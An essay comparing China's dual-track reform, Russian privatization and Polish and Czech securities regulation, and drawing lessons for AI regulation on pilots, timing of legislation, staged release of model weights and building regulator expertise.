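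*How Reform Worked in China* (Qian, 2002) reports that the Chinese economy grew by about 9 percent a year over the last 22 years of the twentieth century, and that the number of people in absolute poverty fell from over 250 million to about 50 million. Qian attributes much of this to "transitional institutions", imperfect arrangements that made the economy more efficient without threatening the people in power. He points out that Russia and China both lacked the rule of law and secure private property in the 1990s, so the absence of ideal institutions cannot explain why China did so much better than Russia.

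Bramall, in *Chinese Transition Paths*, objects that the dual track created a class of people who profited from the gap between the two prices by buying goods cheaply from the state and reselling them on the market. He traces much of China's present inequality in wealth to this trade. In the textbook version, the tractor factory still gets its steel, but the official who allocates the quota can take bribes for it.

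Che and Facchini's *Dual Track Reforms* identifies another weakness. If the state controls prices but not quantities, people can trade across periods, for instance by buying goods at the low price and selling them later for more. The losses from this trading can cancel the gains or fall on people the system was supposed to protect. The paper concludes that the dual track keeps its appeal only where the state controlled both prices and quantities to begin with.

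Managers in Poland and Hungary had also grown rich from two prices for the same good in the last years of communism. The main difference in theory is enforcement. If the mill can secretly sell its quota on the market, the tractor factory loses its protection and has to buy steel at 180 yuan instead of 100. Lau and colleagues' result depends on a feasible plan and a state that keeps enforcing it. Neither condition held in the Soviet Union as it collapsed in 1991.

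### Whether Eastern Europe could have copied China

Critics of the Chinese model also object more generally that China would have grown quickly under almost any sensible reform. Sachs, Woo and colleagues (1994), in *Structural Factors in the Economic Reforms of China*, argue that the main difference between the two economies was their structure before reform. Most Chinese were peasants, far more than the farms needed. They had no subsidized state jobs to lose, so they moved into new industries once the government let them, and both they and the new firms gained.

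The Soviet Union and Eastern Europe were urban and had too much industry. Jobs in state firms were so heavily subsidized that workers would not leave them for more productive ones. Cutting the subsidies created millions of losers with the power to resist, but new firms could not find workers while the subsidies remained. On this view, China could reform without creating losers because the labour for its new economy came from outside the old state sector, and Eastern Europe had no comparable reserve. Sachs and colleagues add that China's state enterprises did worse than the rest of its economy and so cannot account for its success.

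Qian answers part of this with figures. Most of China's growth came from outside agriculture, and by the late 1990s farming made up about 16 percent of output, roughly the same share as in Poland and the Soviet Union in the early 1980s. He also argues that foreign money doesn't explain the growth, because foreign investment was tiny throughout the 1980s and made up only about a tenth of total investment at its peak. He adds that if having rich neighbours were enough, East Germany should have gained more from West Germany than China did from Hong Kong and Taiwan.

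Still, Sachs and colleagues argue that farms supplied the workers for the growth, not that farms produced it. Qian accepts that rural savings and labour may have helped to drive industrialization, but insists that something in industry also had to change before it could use them. The two accounts are compatible, and if both are right, another country could have copied China's institutions without getting China's results.

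A later paper, *Reforms in Eastern Europe and the Former Soviet Union*, goes further and claims that East Asian gradualism "could not, and did not, work" there. "Did not" overstates the evidence. The late Soviet reforms gave enterprises more freedom while the state was losing control of them, so they were hardly a test of a dual track with an enforced plan. "Could not" is convincing for Russia in 1992, when there was no longer a working plan to keep, but less certain for the Soviet Union of 1985, which still had one.

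The useful part of the Chinese case for AI is the condition that Lau and colleagues attach to it. Suppose a state exempts small models from its rules while it learns to supervise large ones. This also creates two tracks, and a developer can profit from getting a large model treated as a small one. If the agency cannot tell when this happens, it will learn little from the arrangement, and the public will get less protection than the law is meant to provide.

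### A full regime or a pilot

An example with invented numbers shows how these considerations combine for AI. Suppose a government is considering a full oversight regime, and only two periods matter, each a few years long. A well-designed regime brings a net gain of 10 per period. A badly designed one does net harm of 10 per period, perhaps because it burdens useful systems and misses dangerous ones. The two are equally likely, and it becomes clear during the first period which kind the regime is. Repealing it brings a loss of 6.

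The government could instead start with a pilot one fifth the size of the full regime, with one fifth of every gain, loss and repeal cost. If the pilot works, the government expands it in the second period. By then, companies have built products and habits on the assumption that most of them face no rules, so expansion carries an extra cost, *e*.

| | Regime turns out good | Regime turns out bad | Average |
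| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full adoption | 10 + 10 = 20 | −10 − 6 = −16 | 2 |
| Pilot, then expand or repeal | 2 + 10 − *e* = 12 − *e* | −2 − 1.2 = −3.2 | 4.4 − 0.5*e* |
| Pilot that teaches nothing | 2 + 2 = 4 | −2 − 2 = −4 | 0 |

The pilot is better than full adoption as long as *e* is below 4.8. Both have an expected value of zero in the first period, when the government is guessing. The pilot is better because it keeps the loss from a bad guess small and still allows most of the benefit of a good one.

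A pilot loses this advantage if the government learns nothing from it. For example, a voluntary pilot might attract mainly developers who were already careful. The government would then reach the second period knowing no more than before, and its best option would be to leave the pilot running, for an expected value of zero. Full adoption would still be worth 2, because a regime that covers everyone shows whether it works.

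In practice a pilot will probably be partly informative. With *e* at 2, it would have to reveal the truth roughly 59 percent of the time to match full adoption. This is harder when the parts of the regime depend on each other. If audits are useless without agreed standards, a pilot of audits alone will fail, and the government may wrongly conclude that the full regime would fail too.

The comparison also depends on the even odds. If the government has good reason to think that the regime is well designed, the pilot gives up most of a probable gain for a whole period, which is the loss from delay in Dewatripont and Roland's model. Once the chance of a good regime exceeds about 62 percent, full adoption is better even if *e* is zero.

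The example lets us state the Collingridge dilemma exactly. In the first period, the government can impose the full regime without incurring *e*, but it does not know whether the regime is any good. In the second period it knows, but it must incur *e* to act on that knowledge. If *e* is small, a pilot solves the dilemma. At 4.8, *e* exactly cancels the advantage of the pilot, and above that the government does better to risk the full regime at the start. If *e* is above 8, the government would not expand even a successful pilot, because expansion would bring in less than the 2 it gets by leaving the pilot alone.

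Laws, like technologies, become harder to change, though the dilemma is usually stated only for technology. If repealing the full regime costs *R* instead of 6, for any *R* up to 10, the pilot is the better choice whenever *e* is less than 0.8*R*. A government should therefore start with the pilot when a bad law would be hard to repeal and the technology would be fairly easy to rein in later. It should start with the full regime when the law would be easy to repeal and the technology hard to rein in. A law that expires unless parliament renews it has a low *R*, which strengthens the case for starting with the full regime.

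Nobody can measure *e* or *R* precisely for AI, but much of the disagreement over when to legislate is about which is larger.

### Waiting to legislate

In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, the American legal scholars Dickinson and Frazier (2025) worry mostly about *R*. They think lawmakers are much more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long, and they compare writing detailed AI statutes now to "pouring wet cement during an earthquake". In their account, lock-in keeps a new statute in force even if it is poorly designed.

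Their example from AI is the computing threshold. California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act both used training computation to select the most powerful models for stricter duties. Dickinson and Frazier argue that many more models than the drafters intended have passed such thresholds or soon will, and that computation may be a poor predictor of harm.

They also recall a Californian rule on the flammability of furniture fabric. Manufacturers applied it across the country, using chemicals whose harm to health people understood only later. The case shows that one state's mistake can spread nationwide. A good rule from a large state might spread just as far, though, so the case is an argument for careful drafting as much as for delay.

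Dickinson and Frazier would rely on the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case, to regulate AI while legislators wait. If a company knows its chatbot is making false and damaging statements and keeps publishing them, the person harmed can sue for defamation. If an autonomous system injures someone, a court can ask whether its design was defective or its operator careless. Lawsuits reveal facts about failures that no legislature could have predicted. This makes waiting informative, as any delay must be in Dewatripont and Roland's model.

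In the example, a government that passes no law in the first period, but learns as much from lawsuits as it would have from a pilot, can expect 5 minus half of *e*. This is slightly better than the pilot, because there is never anything to repeal. But *e* would probably be larger after several years with no rules than after several years with a few, and if the difference is more than 1.2, the pilot is better.

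Courts would probably teach us less than a pilot would. They learn from harms that have already happened, to people who know the cause and can afford to sue. That works reasonably well for defamation or a car crash, but much less well for a small harm to millions of people or a disaster that a court could examine only afterwards. Dickinson and Frazier accept that genuinely new, systemic risks may call for narrow, temporary statutes while the common law handles the rest.

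Dickinson and Frazier's pessimism about politics also weakens their argument for waiting. They would prefer statutes that come up for regular review, but they do not expect American legislators to keep reviewing them. The same legislators would have to act on what was learned by waiting, so the option to legislate later is worth little if they are unlikely to use it. Dickinson and Frazier can reply that judges will keep adapting the law whatever legislators do, but whether that is enough depends on which harms courts can handle.

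### Waiting to deploy

A government can also respond to uncertainty by slowing the technology's adoption. In a 2023 model, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study a technology, such as generative AI, that makes many industries more productive but may prove dangerous. Because society learns about the danger over time, they find that industries should adopt the technology gradually. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress becomes a reason to adopt more slowly, because there is more to lose. Companies that do not bear the full damage will adopt too fast, which gives the state a reason to intervene.

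Guillouet and Martimort (2020), in *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency*, reach a related result for environmental risks with a tipping point. They show that limiting the risky activity at the beginning is the best policy when the tipping point is unlikely to come early. The limit helps because, in their model, decision-makers who think the danger is remote would otherwise increase the activity too quickly.

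So the same ignorance about AI can support opposite policies. Dickinson and Frazier want to hold back the law until people know more, while Acemoglu and Lensman's result supports holding back the technology. The worked example also applies if the uncertain project is the release of a powerful AI system instead of a law, the pilot is a limited release, and *e* is the extra cost of expanding late. With a gain or loss of 10 a period and a cost of 6 to withdraw the system, the sums are the same as before, and a limited release is better while *e* is below 4.8. But if companies will not limit the release on their own, the state needs a rule to make them do it, so caution about the technology then requires early legislation.

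Delaying deployment therefore requires trusting legislators with at least one early rule, which may be badly drafted and hard to repeal. If legislation is delayed instead, the technology will keep spreading, and *e* may rise quickly because AI systems are improving from month to month.

The choice between regulating now and waiting should depend on which mistake would be harder to undo. A developer can correct a chatbot that gives poor tax advice and compensate its users, so legislators can wait for evidence. Once a developer publishes a model that helps people make biological weapons, nobody can recall the copies, so it makes more sense to delay the release, even under a crude rule that the legislature will have to rewrite.

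Both kinds of waiting also require someone to collect information. During a complete halt to deployment, this can come only from laboratory tests, which leaves no experience of how people use a system. A period without legislation produces plenty of that experience, but much of it stays inside companies unless someone sues. A duty to report serious incidents would help in either case, and it would be easy to repeal if the reports turned out to be useless.

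## Privatizing before the rules were ready: Russia

Between late 1992 and the middle of 1994, Russia transferred about 14,000 state enterprises to new owners. Its first full statute on joint-stock companies took effect only in January 1996. By then the government had also begun to hand some of its largest oil and metals companies to a few Moscow banks. These transfers were much harder to reverse than a reporting rule, because a later government could not easily recover a factory whose owners had moved its money abroad. Russia is therefore a good case of what happens when a reform that is hard to undo comes before the institutions needed to police it.

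### Why the designers put ownership first

When Anatoly Chubais took charge of Russia's privatization agency in October 1991, the country had no privatization program. Politicians were still arguing about whether to privatize before stabilizing the economy. In *Privatizing Russia*, Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993) explained the reasoning behind the program that followed, which they had helped to shape.

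They argued that politicians wanted the waste in state firms. Surplus jobs won votes or prevented unrest, so politicians subsidized managers who kept the workers on. Ignorance could not explain all of the waste, they said, because everyone knew how inefficient ordinary coal mines and state farms were, and governments kept paying for them anyway.

Suppose a governor wants a tractor factory to keep 500 workers it does not need, which lowers its profit by $1 million a year. A salaried director loses nothing when profit falls, so a small favour is enough to persuade him. A director who owns a fifth of the shares loses $200,000, and the other shareholders, who lose $800,000, will object. The governor then needs a much larger subsidy to get the same result. Boycko and colleagues called the goal of reducing politicians' influence over firms "depoliticization", and they did not think privatization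 alone could achieve it. Firms would also need competitors, outside shareholders strong enough to put pressure on a bad director, and lenders who cared about getting their money back.

They wanted speed for political reasons. Freeing prices and cutting subsidies hurt people immediately. Giving out free or cheap shares could win the reformers support, but a slow giveaway would have won them little. In a comment on the paper, Sachs recalled that he and the three economists had advised "speed above perfection" in distributing shares because the reforms were so precarious at the start. They thought speed was worth it even if it meant giving a great deal to insiders.

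Boycko and colleagues made fairly modest claims about law. They expected privatization to create owners who paid taxes and would therefore oppose state interference. Hoff and Stiglitz (2002), in *After the Big Bang*, report a widespread and more ambitious belief that the new owners would become a powerful constituency for the rule of law. If that was right, reformers did not have to wait for good courts before privatizing, because the new owners would soon demand them.

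### Vouchers, 1992 to 1994

In June 1992 President Boris Yeltsin ordered large and medium-sized state firms to re-register as companies, with the state holding all the shares at first. Managers and workers then chose one of three packages of benefits:

- Workers received a quarter of the shares free but without votes, and top managers could buy 5 percent cheaply. About 21 percent of firms chose this.
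- Managers and workers together bought 51 percent, with votes, at 1.7 times the book value of July 1992. Inflation had made this a very low price, and 78 percent of firms chose it.
- Managers could buy up to 40 percent at very low prices if they promised not to go bankrupt. Only about 1 percent chose this.

From October 1992, some 150 million Russians could collect a voucher at their local savings bank for 25 rubles, or about five US cents. People had collected almost 97 percent of the vouchers by the end of January 1993. They could sell them, put them into an investment fund or use them to bid for shares. In the usual bid, a person handed in a voucher and received as many shares as it bought at the auction's clearing price. The first auctions, in December 1992, covered 18 firms. By October 1993, auctions had covered 5,925 firms, which employed about a third of Russia's industrial workers.

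The average firm sold only about 22 percent of its shares this way, so insiders gained control even though the public received vouchers. Two small surveys, covering 55 firms in total, found that managers and workers together owned 61 to 70 percent of the shares on average. In the survey that separated the two groups, managers held about 17 percent, but they controlled far more because workers tended to vote with them. *Employee Ownership and Corporate Governance in Russia* (2008) describes employees who obeyed their directors and a state that did nothing meaningful to check those directors.

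Boycko and colleagues considered a Polish plan for mutual funds that would hold large stakes and supervise managers. They rejected it partly because they thought politicians would capture the funds, and partly because the managers' lobby would have fought it. They hoped that large shareholders would emerge anyway as investors bought vouchers in bulk. Some large shareholders did emerge, but directors resisted by physically threatening challengers at shareholder meetings, rigging votes and refusing to record share sales. Some directors illegally rewrote the company charter to give each shareholder one vote, regardless of how many shares they held.

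Boycko and colleagues expected the voucher funds to gain influence over time. Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski tested this in *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms* by surveying 148 funds, which made up 69 percent of the sector by size and held shares in about 5,000 firms. The funds had relatively little influence on how those firms were run, because insiders dominated the firms.

### What the auction prices implied

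The auctions also put a price on Russian industry. By the end of June 1993, buyers had paid vouchers worth perhaps $150 million for about 3 percent of it. At that rate, all of it was worth about $5 billion, roughly as much as one large American company. At auction prices, ZIL, a truck maker with 103,000 employees and a good deal of Moscow land, was worth $16 million, only about twice as much as a Moscow hotel with 154 employees.

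Boycko and colleagues tried to explain why the prices were so low. American manufacturers were worth about $100,000 per employee and Russian ones about $100, a thousandfold difference. Russian wages were around a tenth of Western wages, which would explain a factor of ten if company values were proportional to wages, but would leave a factor of a hundred. Lack of money could not explain the rest, because perhaps $15 billion had left Russia in 1992 and foreigners were free to bid. Boycko and colleagues concluded that buyers expected workers, managers and the state to take about 99 percent of what should have gone to shareholders.

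At the paper's presentation, the economist Robert Shiller found it hard to believe that investors gave the average firm almost no chance of making profits and paying them out. The 99 percent figure is certainly rough, since it comes from prices in a market only months old. But the price of a voucher doubled after Yeltsin defeated a hostile parliament in October 1993, so buyers seemed to care a great deal about whether their property would be safe. The designers therefore had a warning about missing legal protection two years before the state gave up its most valuable companies.

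### Loans for shares

The voucher program left most natural-resource companies under state control. Selling them required the agreement of the whole government, which in 1993 was mostly hostile to reform. In 1995 the government was short of money and Yeltsin faced an election the following year. A group of bankers offered to lend to the state and take blocks of shares in these companies as security. If the state failed to repay in 1996, the banks could sell the shares. The state didn't repay, and the banks generally sold the shares to firms they were connected with.

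The government held auctions in late 1995 to decide which bank would make each loan. Banks that helped run the auctions also won them, often after the organizers had disqualified a rival. A loan of $170.1 million, against a minimum of $170 million, secured a 38 percent stake in the mining company Norilsk Nickel, although a competitor had offered $355 million. Bank Menatep, headed by Mikhail Khodorkovsky, secured 45 percent of the oil company Yukos for $159 million, $9 million above the minimum.

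Kraakman, Black and Tarassova (2000), in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance*, used Yukos's own accounts to estimate how much revenue the new owners took. In 1996 Yukos reported revenue of $8.60 per barrel of oil, about $4 less than the roughly $12.60 they calculated it should have earned. If their estimate is right, around 32 cents of every dollar Yukos should have earned never reached the accounts. They concluded that the controlling owners had taken it. Owners usually do this by selling the oil below the market price to a trading company they also control, which resells it at the market price. The state then loses tax on the missing revenue, and the other shareholders lose their part of the profit.

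A majority owner can make more by taking money from a company than by improving it. If the owner holds 51 percent of the shares and the state taxes profits at 35 percent, the owner gets 33 cents of each extra dollar of honest profit. The owner keeps all of a diverted dollar, unless someone finds out and can do something about it. Boycko and colleagues had counted on ownership to make managers care about profit, but this works only if shareholders have no easier way to take the company's money.

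### The advisers change their minds

Kraakman and colleagues helped write Russia's company and securities laws and supported rapid privatization. In 2000 they wrote that its supporters, "ourselves among them", had hoped the profit motive would soon revive the old state firms, but that this had not happened.

Kraakman and colleagues blamed the poor results of Russia's privatization mainly on self-dealing, in which managers or controlling owners enrich themselves at their firm's expense. They argued that rapid mass privatization will probably lead to a great deal of self-dealing unless a country can already control it, which a country just leaving central planning cannot do. The loans-for-shares program made matters worse by selling the biggest companies cheaply to people who were already good at self-dealing, and who then used their wealth to influence the government. Kraakman and colleagues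 also blamed heavy taxes, corruption, organized crime and hostile officials, which could make a business unprofitable for an owner who wanted to run it honestly.

A better statute would not have been enough. The 1996 company law was designed to depend as little as possible on courts, but someone still had to trace money through shell companies and make the owners return it. Few Russian judges, prosecutors or accountants could do that, and the owners invented new schemes faster than officials learned to recognize the old ones. Fox and Heller (2000), in *Corporate Governance Lessons from Russian Enterprise Fiascoes*, trace part of the trouble to decisions made at privatization, which left many firms with boundaries that made no economic sense and gave insiders the shares. Courts would have struggled to correct either afterwards.

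It seems to follow that a government should build its controls before it sells large firms, but Kraakman and colleagues saw a difficulty. A securities agency has nothing to practise on in a country without private companies. Its investigators learn to recognize sham contracts by pursuing them, and judges need real disputes to develop workable rules. A government therefore has to build controls before or alongside large privatizations, but they cannot fully develop until it has privatized some firms.

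This favours privatizing in stages. A government can sell shops and smaller firms early, then a limited number of large ones, and keep the most valuable companies until its agencies have shown that they can detect theft. Russia came close to this by accident, because opponents of reform had kept the oil companies out of the voucher program. The new agencies could have spent some years learning on less valuable companies, such as tractor factories, but the government gave up that chance with loans for shares.

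The new owners also did not demand better law, though many people had expected them to. Hoff and Stiglitz built a model to explain why. In an invented example of the idea, an owner who invests in a firm ends up with 100 if the rule of law arrives and 20 if it does not. An owner who strips the firm's assets ends up with 50 in a lawless country and 40 in a lawful one, where the stripping may be investigated. Investing pays better only if the chance of lawful government is above one in three. If owners think the chance is lower, they strip their firms, and after that they are better off if the rule of law never comes. Every owner would have preferred to invest under good law, but too few have a reason to ask for it.

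### Whether waiting would have helped

Defenders of the program answer that delay was worse. Ukraine privatized its large firms more slowly than Russia, and its economy did worse. This is a fair objection to delay alone, but Ukraine did not use the time to build honest courts or a capable securities agency, so it never tried the staging that Kraakman and colleagues had in mind.

The defenders also point out that insiders were already taking assets while the state still owned the firms. Nobody in Moscow could supervise thousands of directors after the ministries lost control, and a director could sell state goods through a private firm without owning any shares. Kraakman and colleagues accept much of this, and say that self-dealing would have continued in state firms, though perhaps on a smaller scale. Privatization should therefore be blamed only for the additional theft, which nobody has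 measured. They add that privatization also did harm that would not have arisen otherwise, because people who see theft accompany privatization turn against it and sometimes against later reforms.

Different owners might not have behaved better. The economist Bim (1996) observed that the incentives and conduct of Russia's outside owners were no less troublesome than those of the managers. If he was right, a privatization program that kept insiders out would still have needed someone to police the owners.

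Boycko and colleagues defended the insiders' shares as necessary to get any privatization plan approved. Groups demanding total worker ownership looked like the greatest threat in parliament, and the reformers won their support against the managers' lobby by offering workers a large share. Stanley Fischer, an economist who discussed the paper, agreed that Russia should not have waited for a perfect scheme, because getting firms out of direct state control was crucial. But he complained that Boycko and colleagues blamed politics for every decision they disliked, when there was presumably more than one way to satisfy the politicians.

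These replies are much stronger when applied to the vouchers than to the loans-for-shares program. In 1992 the state was losing control of its factories anyway, and the reformers had little time to act. In 1995 the state still held large stakes in the oil companies, and it gave them up for small loans.

### What happened inside the firms

Case histories like Yukos can mislead because scandals attract more attention than ordinary firms. *The Productivity Effects of Privatization* (Brown, Earle and Telegdy, 2005) instead tracks nearly all the originally state-owned manufacturing firms in Hungary, Romania, Russia and Ukraine. It measures multifactor productivity, or how much a firm produces from given amounts of inputs such as labour and capital.

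Governments tended to privatize better firms, so simply comparing private firms with state firms overstates the benefits of privatization. To correct for this, the three economists compared each firm with its own past in an earlier paper, *Does Privatization Raise Productivity* (2005). But a firm that was already improving by 3 percent a year before its sale might have gone on improving under state ownership. Their later and preferred method therefore also allows each firm its own rate of growth.

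| Effect of majority privatization on productivity | Each firm compared with its own past | Also allowing for each firm's own growth rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Romania | +28% | +15% |
| Hungary | +22% | +8% |
| Ukraine | +3% | +2% |
| Russia | −4% | −3% |
| Foreign owners, all four countries | about +44% | +18% to +35% |

The stricter method cut the estimate for Hungary by almost two-thirds, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any single figure. But the ranking of the countries and the gap between Russia and the two Central and Eastern European countries stayed the same. Under domestic owners, gains appeared within a year in Hungary, Romania and Ukraine but took five years in Russia.

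Privatization hurt workers less than they had feared. *Does Privatization Hurt Workers* (Earle, Brown and Telegdy, 2008) found no sign of general job losses in the same four countries. Wages fell by 3 to 5 percent under domestic owners in Hungary and Russia. For Russia, these results fit the worry that managers who depended on their workers' votes would avoid painful changes.

The Russian results are consistent with owners taking money out of their firms, but the results from other countries complicate that explanation. Romania had the largest gains, although its courts were poorly regarded in the 1990s. Ukraine's results were slightly better than Russia's, although its economy as a whole did worse. These estimates compare private firms with state firms in the same country, so they cannot show why a country as a whole declined. Brown and colleagues say the pattern casts doubt on several common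 explanations of when privatization works.

Foreign owners raised productivity by at least 18 percent even in Russia, where they had to use the same courts as everyone else. One possible reason is that many foreign companies answer to auditors, lenders and regulators at home. If so, a firm may behave well under weak local rules because stronger rules elsewhere still bind it. But foreign owners also brought money, technology and customers, and the estimates cannot separate the effects of these from those of good governance.

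### Steps in AI that nobody can take back

None of these studies is about AI, so any lessons for AI are inferences. Russia's experience suggests asking, before each step in deploying a model, what a regulator could still do if that step proved to be a mistake.

Most commercial models run on servers that the developer controls or rents, and users only send requests to them. If such a model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can restrict or withdraw it within hours, and a regulator with the right powers can order the developer to do so. This is no longer possible once the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model or retrain it to drop its safeguards.

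Published model weights are even harder to recover than oil companies. The Russian state eventually recovered most of Yukos by jailing Khodorkovsky in 2003 and seizing the company's main production unit for unpaid taxes. This was brutal and ruined the minority shareholders, but it was possible because the oil fields could still be seized.

A few other steps are just as final. A thief who copies the weights can spread them as widely as a developer who publishes them, and a researcher who publishes a method for making models more dangerous cannot withdraw it. Many other steps create lock-in, meaning that they can be reversed, but with difficulty. A benefits office that dismisses its caseworkers and relies on a model can hire people again, though it may take years to recover the skill it lost. Governments have more time to deal with lock-in than with steps that are final.

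Reporting duties, audits and fines can follow the first release of a model served by its developer, because the developer still controls it. If the weights are published, the important checks have to come before release. Someone must test what the model can do with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them. An outside agency must see the results in time, have staff who understand them, and have the power to stop the release. Security against theft has to start even earlier, before training produces weights worth stealing.

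An AI agency would also face the problem that Kraakman and colleagues found in Russia, because its staff cannot learn to judge dangerous models well without examining real ones. Staged release could help too. A developer might first offer a model on its own servers, then give the weights to a few outside laboratories under contract, and publish them only if neither stage reveals a serious danger. The agency would learn at each stage while it could still intervene. It could also study weaker models whose weights are already public, to see what people do with them.

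The replies to Kraakman and colleagues also apply to AI. Holding back a model achieves little if anyone can already download an equally capable one, just as keeping a factory in state hands achieved little if its director was already stripping its assets. The case for delay is strongest for models well ahead of anything already published. Even then, delay is useful only if the agency uses the time to learn how to test models. Ukraine, roughly speaking, failed to use its own delay to improve its courts.

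Like Boycko and colleagues, supporters of open release sometimes argue that spreading ownership will break the hold of a powerful few. Vouchers did this badly because managers could outvote or cheat the other shareholders. Published weights avoid this problem because everyone who downloads them gets a complete copy without reducing anyone else's. The Russian case therefore gives little reason to object to publishing models that are not dangerous.

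## Regulators, enforcement and borrowed law

Russia's securities regulators had to learn their jobs while insiders were already looting thousands of newly private firms. Poland's regulators had an easier start. The Warsaw stock exchange listed nine companies when the Polish Securities Commission began work in 1991, and only 22 two years later. The Czech government put nearly a thousand companies on the Prague exchange in 1993 and left their supervision to an office in the finance ministry.

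*Coase versus the Coasians* (Glaeser, Johnson and Shleifer, 2001) compares securities regulation in Poland and the Czech Republic. The two countries' experience is probably the closest historical parallel to building an AI regulator, because both governments had to design supervision almost from nothing for a new market.

### Two securities laws

The two countries were fairly alike in most other ways. They freed most prices within a year of each other, and the EBRD gave them nearly the same scores for almost every kind of reform. Their courts were about equally weak. Both countries scored 5 out of 10 on one index of fair access to justice in the mid-1990s, when rich countries scored 7.5 or 10. Their company laws differed only a little. Poland scored 3 on a six-point scale of protection for small shareholders, about the world average, and the Czech Republic scored 2.

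Czech and Polish leaders had different ideas about regulation. Václav Klaus, the Czech finance minister and later prime minister, said in 1995 that the task had been conceptually simple, since one only had to apply University of Chicago economics. In Poland, Balcerowicz distrusted detailed industrial policy just as much, but he thought states were naturally good at making and enforcing laws.

Poland's securities law took effect in April 1991. A company that wanted to sell shares to the public needed the commission's permission and had to publish a prospectus. It then had to report its finances monthly, quarterly, twice a year and annually, and publish anything else that mattered to investors. Anyone whose stake passed 10 percent had to declare it, and a buyer who passed 50 percent had to offer to buy everyone else's shares. The Czech act, in force from January 1993, required companies to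 report once a year, but it did not require permission, a prospectus, the declaration of large stakes or an offer to the remaining shareholders.

The Polish law also made market intermediaries responsible for much of the policing. James Landis, who designed American securities regulation in the 1930s, had reasoned that an agency cannot watch every company and trader, but it can license the brokers, accountants and advisers they all have to work through, and threaten to take those licences away. These intermediaries are fewer than the companies and have more to lose by angering the regulator. In Poland, brokers had to pass the commission's exam and practise "honest trading", a phrase the commission could interpret. The commission could also inspect brokerage firms' books. The banks that held investment funds' assets had to refuse illegal instructions. Czech brokers needed a licence too, but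 it was easy to get, and the Czech act did not regulate investment advisers.

Both regulators could issue fines and revoke licences, but the Polish commission could discipline a broker without going to court first. A broker who objected had to appeal, so the broker, not the commission, had to wait for slow judges.

### Why an official would bother to investigate

Glaeser and colleagues use a small model to explain why such details matter. An official has to decide whether a suspect broke a rule. The official can investigate, which takes time and effort, or can let every suspect go or punish every suspect without investigating. The official places some value on a just decision, but may also gain from each punishment, such as through a promotion or a larger budget. A regulator whose career depends on finding violations may gain a lot from punishing people, while an independent judge gains nothing.

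Suppose one suspect in five is guilty and a just decision is worth 10 to the official. These invented numbers give the following average payoffs per case:

| Official's gain from each punishment | Let everyone go | Punish everyone | Investigate, at a cost of 2.5 | Investigate, at a cost of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (independent judge) | 8 | 2 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 4 (motivated regulator) | 8 | 6 | 8.3 | 5.8 |
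| 8 (overzealous regulator) | 8 | 10 | 9.1 | 6.6 |

When an investigation costs 2.5, the judge lets everyone go, the motivated regulator investigates, and the overzealous one punishes everyone without investigating. When it costs 5, nobody investigates. At that cost, raising the reward for punishment only turns an official who ignores every case into one who punishes everyone. With these numbers, no reward will get an official to investigate if the cost is above 3.2. But if companies have to publish enough information to lower the cost to 1.5, even the judge will investigate.

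An official who hopes for a job in the industry may hurt their chances by punishing anyone, so they will generally find no violations.

In these terms, Poland's independent commission had a stronger motive to find violations than a ministry with many other responsibilities, and disclosure and licensed intermediaries made violations easier to find. This is a plausible reading of the two laws, but Glaeser and colleagues inferred the officials' motives and the difficulty of finding violations from the legal texts and a few cases, without measuring either.

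### Tunnelling in Prague

The Czech government gave away most large firms in two waves of vouchers between 1992 and 1994. Investment funds came to hold large stakes in these firms, and fund managers soon found ways to rob both the firms and the funds' own investors, a practice Czechs called tunnelling.

Suppose a fund owns shares in a brewery worth 100 million crowns. The fund's managers and the brewery's directors set up an offshore company together, and the fund sells it the shares for 40 million, which loses the fund's investors 60 million. The brewery then sells its beer to the same offshore company below the market price, so the brewery's other shareholders lose money too. Czech law allowed the share sale to take place off the exchange at any price, and nobody had to publish the buyer's name. Small shareholders might not learn of the beer contract until an annual report came out several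 months later, if at all.

The two markets developed very differently:

| | Poland | Czech Republic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listed companies, 1994 / 1998 | 44 / 218 | 1,024 / 283 |
| Total market value, 1994 / 1998 (US$ billion) | 3.1 / 20.5 | 5.9 / 12.0 |
| Market value as a share of national output, 1994 / 1998 | 3% / 14% | 15% / 24% |
| Private companies selling shares to the public for the first time, 1991–98 | 136 | 0 |
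| Money raised in public share offerings, 1996–98 (US$ billion) | 2.5 | 0 |

Some of these rows mean less than they seem to. The fall in Czech listings was partly inevitable, since vouchers had put hundreds of firms on the exchange that hardly anyone traded. By value, the Czech market was twice as large in 1998 as in 1994, and still larger than Poland's as a share of the economy, although *Coase v. the Coasians* (Johnson and Shleifer 1999), an earlier version of the study, described a "near collapse" of the market.

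The last two rows matter most because a stock market's main purpose is to raise money for companies. In eight years, no private Czech company went public in Prague. The figures leave out sales of new shares to existing shareholders, for which there are no Czech data, and one foreign-controlled Czech company raised $134 million in London, but the gap is still very large.

In 1994 the Polish government privatized Bank Śląski, whose brokerage arm was the largest in the country. When it emerged that the brokers had favoured insiders in handing out the shares, the Polish commission took away the bank's brokerage licence, although the finance ministry objected. An office inside a ministry might not have done this, and in Prague the securities regulators worked for the Czech finance ministry.

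In another Polish case, the conglomerate Elektrim did not disclose in a prospectus that it had agreed to sell part of a valuable subsidiary cheaply. The commission referred the matter to a prosecutor. Meanwhile the shareholders, who now knew about the deal, used company law to try to replace the board, and the top manager had to leave. So the disclosure rule helped the company's owners as well as the regulator.

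### How much two countries can prove

One objection is that the countries also privatized differently. Poland sold large firms slowly, for cash or through managed funds, while the Czechs gave theirs away quickly. Perhaps any regulator would have failed with a thousand companies to watch. Glaeser and colleagues reply that relatively few funds and related firms did much of the tunnelling, and that a small agency could have supervised them. They add that privatized Czech firms generally did better than those the state kept.

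That reply shows that a good Czech regulator could have done more, but it does not separate the effect of the law from the effect of the pace. The Polish commission learned on a handful of companies and grew with its market. A Czech commission with identical powers would have had to start on hundreds of cases before its staff had handled ten. The same faith in markets lay behind both the fast Czech giveaway and the light regulation, so comparing these two countries cannot fully separate the two effects.

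Lobbying by the funds is a less likely explanation for the weak Czech rules. The American legal scholar John Coffee, who drew attention to the thefts as early as 1994, found that the government had chosen the rules before privatization began and before the funds existed. The 1992 act only wrote them into law. The weak rules therefore helped create the funds' opportunities.

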